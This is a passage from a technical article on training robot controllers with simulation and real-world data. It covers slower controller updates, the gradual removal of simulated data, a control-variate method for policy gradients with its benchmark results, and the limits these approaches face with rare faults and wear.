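2. The controller shifts towards actions that the value function overrates.
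3. Those actions lead to states that the data hardly cover, where the estimates are even less reliable.
4. The next update favours more overrated actions, and the cycle repeats.

It starts with a dynamics shift and continues as a policy-induced shift. Learning on the real robot should correct the value function's estimates for overrated actions, as the first section explained, but here the controller changes before those estimates are corrected.

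The team's analysis shows how to slow the controller down. If the value function starts with an error of size $e$, and each of its updates multiplies that error by a factor $q$ below 1, then the resulting distortion in the controller's next update is at most

$$\eta\, C\, q^{M} e.$$

Here $M$ is the number of value-function updates for each controller update, $\eta$ is the controller's learning rate, and $C$ measures how strongly the controller reacts to errors in the value function. If $q$ is 0.9, one value-function update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave 12%. A smaller learning rate reduces the effect of the remaining error.

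**Slower controller updates.** On the real robots, the team updated the controller once for every 20 value-function updates and used a low learning rate. All three robots improved with these settings, but none improved with ordinary settings, even when the team had collected some real data before training. The team changed the update frequency and the learning rate together in the real tests, so those results don't separate the two effects.

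Another precaution was to run the simulation-trained controller on the real robot for 5 to 20 episodes before training it further, so that the value function had some real data to start from. This made learning more stable for the four-legged robot and the car, but the arm learned well without it.

The team also kept old simulated data in the training batches and gradually removed it. In one test, the simulated share fell from 50% to zero over five episodes. The controller learned faster and more stably than when it started with only real data from the unchanged controller. The old data made the change in the training batches less abrupt, and removing it let the controller finish training on real data alone.

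As and colleagues also tried starting with old data at 10% and 90% of each batch. Both worked, so the exact starting share seems to matter less than removing the old data gradually. Starting with more new data made learning faster but less stable.

With these choices, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets. Each setting had only three runs per robot, but the slower controller updates helped on all three robots, which makes that result more convincing.

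Other experiments reused data from earlier training sessions on the same real robot, and learning improved as these data accumulated. The data didn't contain a simulator's errors, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of saving old records than about simulation.

### Using simulation to remove luck

Removing the simulated data protects the controller from the simulator's errors but loses whatever the simulator could still contribute. In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) keep simulated samples throughout training but use them only to reduce chance variation. Hemo and colleagues' method does this for a value function, while this one does it for the *policy gradient*, the estimated direction in which to change the controller's parameters to earn more reward. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control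 Variates* (2022) had already used the idea to estimate the values of actions.

The method makes a few runs on the real system and repeats each one in the simulator, from the same starting state and with the same random numbers for the controller's choices. It also makes many extra simulated runs to find the simulator's average. Each real result $X_{\text{real}}$ then gets a correction:

$$Z = X_{\text{real}} + c\,\big(X_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}\big).$$

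$X_{\text{sim}}$ is the result of the matching simulated run, $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's average, and $c$ is usually negative. The term in brackets averages to zero, so the correction doesn't change the expected result, however wrong the simulator is.

For a small example, suppose we want to estimate a controller's average score. Three real runs score 13, 9 and 14, for an average of 12. The matching simulated runs score 9, 6 and 9, for an average of 8, but the simulator's average over thousands of runs is only 6. The three runs were apparently lucky. With $c = -0.8$, the corrected estimate is

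$$12 - 0.8 \times (8 - 6) = 10.4.$$

If the simulator scored every run 3 points too high, its two averages would be 11 and 9, and the estimate would still be 10.4. A simple average of the real score of 12 and the simulator's long-run average of 6 would be 9, and the same error would raise it to 10.5.

With the best choice of $c$, the variance of the estimate falls to

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = (1-\rho^2)\,\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{real}}),$$

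where $\rho$ is the correlation between matching real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the variance remains, which is as good as having 2.8 times as many real runs. At 0.3, 91% remains and the simulator is almost useless. A correlation of −0.8 is as good as 0.8, because $c$ simply changes sign. In one test, Liu and colleagues reversed the simulator's rewards, so that it rewarded the opposite of the intended behaviour, and the method could still learn.

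In practice, the method has to estimate both $c$ and the simulator's average, so some error remains. The simulator must also be able to start in any state the real system starts in, which ruled out one benchmark robot because the team couldn't reset its contact forces.

### When simulated data helped and when they harmed

Liu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots. The "real" versions had gravity or friction between half and five times the normal value, and the ordinary versions served as the inaccurate simulator. Each update could use 100 real samples and up to 10,000 simulated ones. At that limit, about 99% of the samples are simulated, but this doesn't pull the estimate towards the simulator as it would in a loss that combined real and simulated samples.

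They compared the method with training on real data alone, training on simulated data alone, and two other methods that learn directly from simulated samples with adjusted rewards. *DARC* trains classifiers to estimate how realistic each simulated step is, much as H2O does for its weights, and adjusts the reward accordingly. *PAR* lowers the reward for simulated steps that don't match what it has learned about the real system.

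For the one-legged hopper and two-legged walker, simulated data generally helped or did no harm. When gravity or friction was between half and twice the normal value, the method clearly beat training on real data alone in all eight tests, and no rival did so consistently. The rivals sometimes scored higher because they learn more from simulated data when those data are good. At five times the normal value, the correlation nearly vanished, and the method did about as well as training on real data alone.

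Simulated data tended to hurt performance on the half-cheetah. When friction was between half and twice the normal value, DARC and simulation-only training did significantly worse than training on real data alone, while the control-variate method did about as well as real data alone. PAR did best, but the team had to tune it separately for each robot. At five times the normal friction, DARC, PAR and simulation-only training all failed badly. The control-variate method kept up with real data alone for much of training but later became unstable, possibly because of errors in estimating $c$.

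The table shows the number of tests in which a method's typical final score was less than half of the score with real data alone. The additional tests used 5 runs per method instead of 20.

| Method | 15 main tests | 24 additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control variates | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Simulated data only | 5 | 8 |

The size of the simulator's physics error didn't reliably predict whether simulated data would help. For the hopper, simulated data was more useful when the "real" gravity was twice the normal value than when it was half. Engineers therefore can't choose a safe share of simulated data just by measuring how far a simulator's parameters are from the real ones.

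The control-variate method is safer partly because it relies less on the simulator, so it still needs a lot of real experience. Training ran for up to a million real steps, which would take about 28 hours at ten decisions a second. That would be practical for some robots, but a cooling plant that makes one decision every five minutes would need about nine and a half years.

### Rare events and gradual wear

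Most of these tests varied the objects, their positions or the physics. *HyperSim* comes closer to testing sudden disturbances. It moved the target object in simulation just as the gripper was about to grasp it, and recorded how planning software recovered. In tests on a real robot, a person abruptly moved the object during the task. The controller trained with the simulated disturbances succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on ordinary simulated data. Both had also learned from 35 real demonstrations.

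With 20 trials per controller, the difference in success could just barely be due to chance. But the gripper also reached the moved object in 80% of trials instead of 30%, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. The experiment was a fair test of simulated disturbances, but only for imitation learning, and the disturbance was harmless and happened in every trial.

A rare fault would probably not have occurred in the other experiments. Even the task with the most trials in the RL-Co study had only 64 per controller, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts had about a 6% chance of appearing. Even if the controller handled that fault badly enough to break the machine, its average success rate would hardly change.

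Control variates have another weakness with rare faults. The method gives the real and simulated runs the same starting state and the same random choices by the controller, but it can't match random events in the outside world. If a part breaks during a real run, it probably won't break in the matching simulated run, so the correction can't remove the randomness that the breakage adds. If the few real runs include no breakages, the controller also can't learn about breakages from them, however many the simulator produces.

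Gradually reducing the simulated share to zero could cause the opposite problem. The controller might learn to handle simulated failures at first, then forget how as ordinary real data fill the training batches. As and colleagues didn't test for this. A possible remedy is to keep a small store of simulated failures and remove only the simulated samples of ordinary operation, which real data can replace.

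The experiments were also too short to include months of wear. Saved data helped As and colleagues' robots because the machines changed little between sessions. After months of wear, old records could mislead the controller, so Zhan and colleagues left them out for the boilers.
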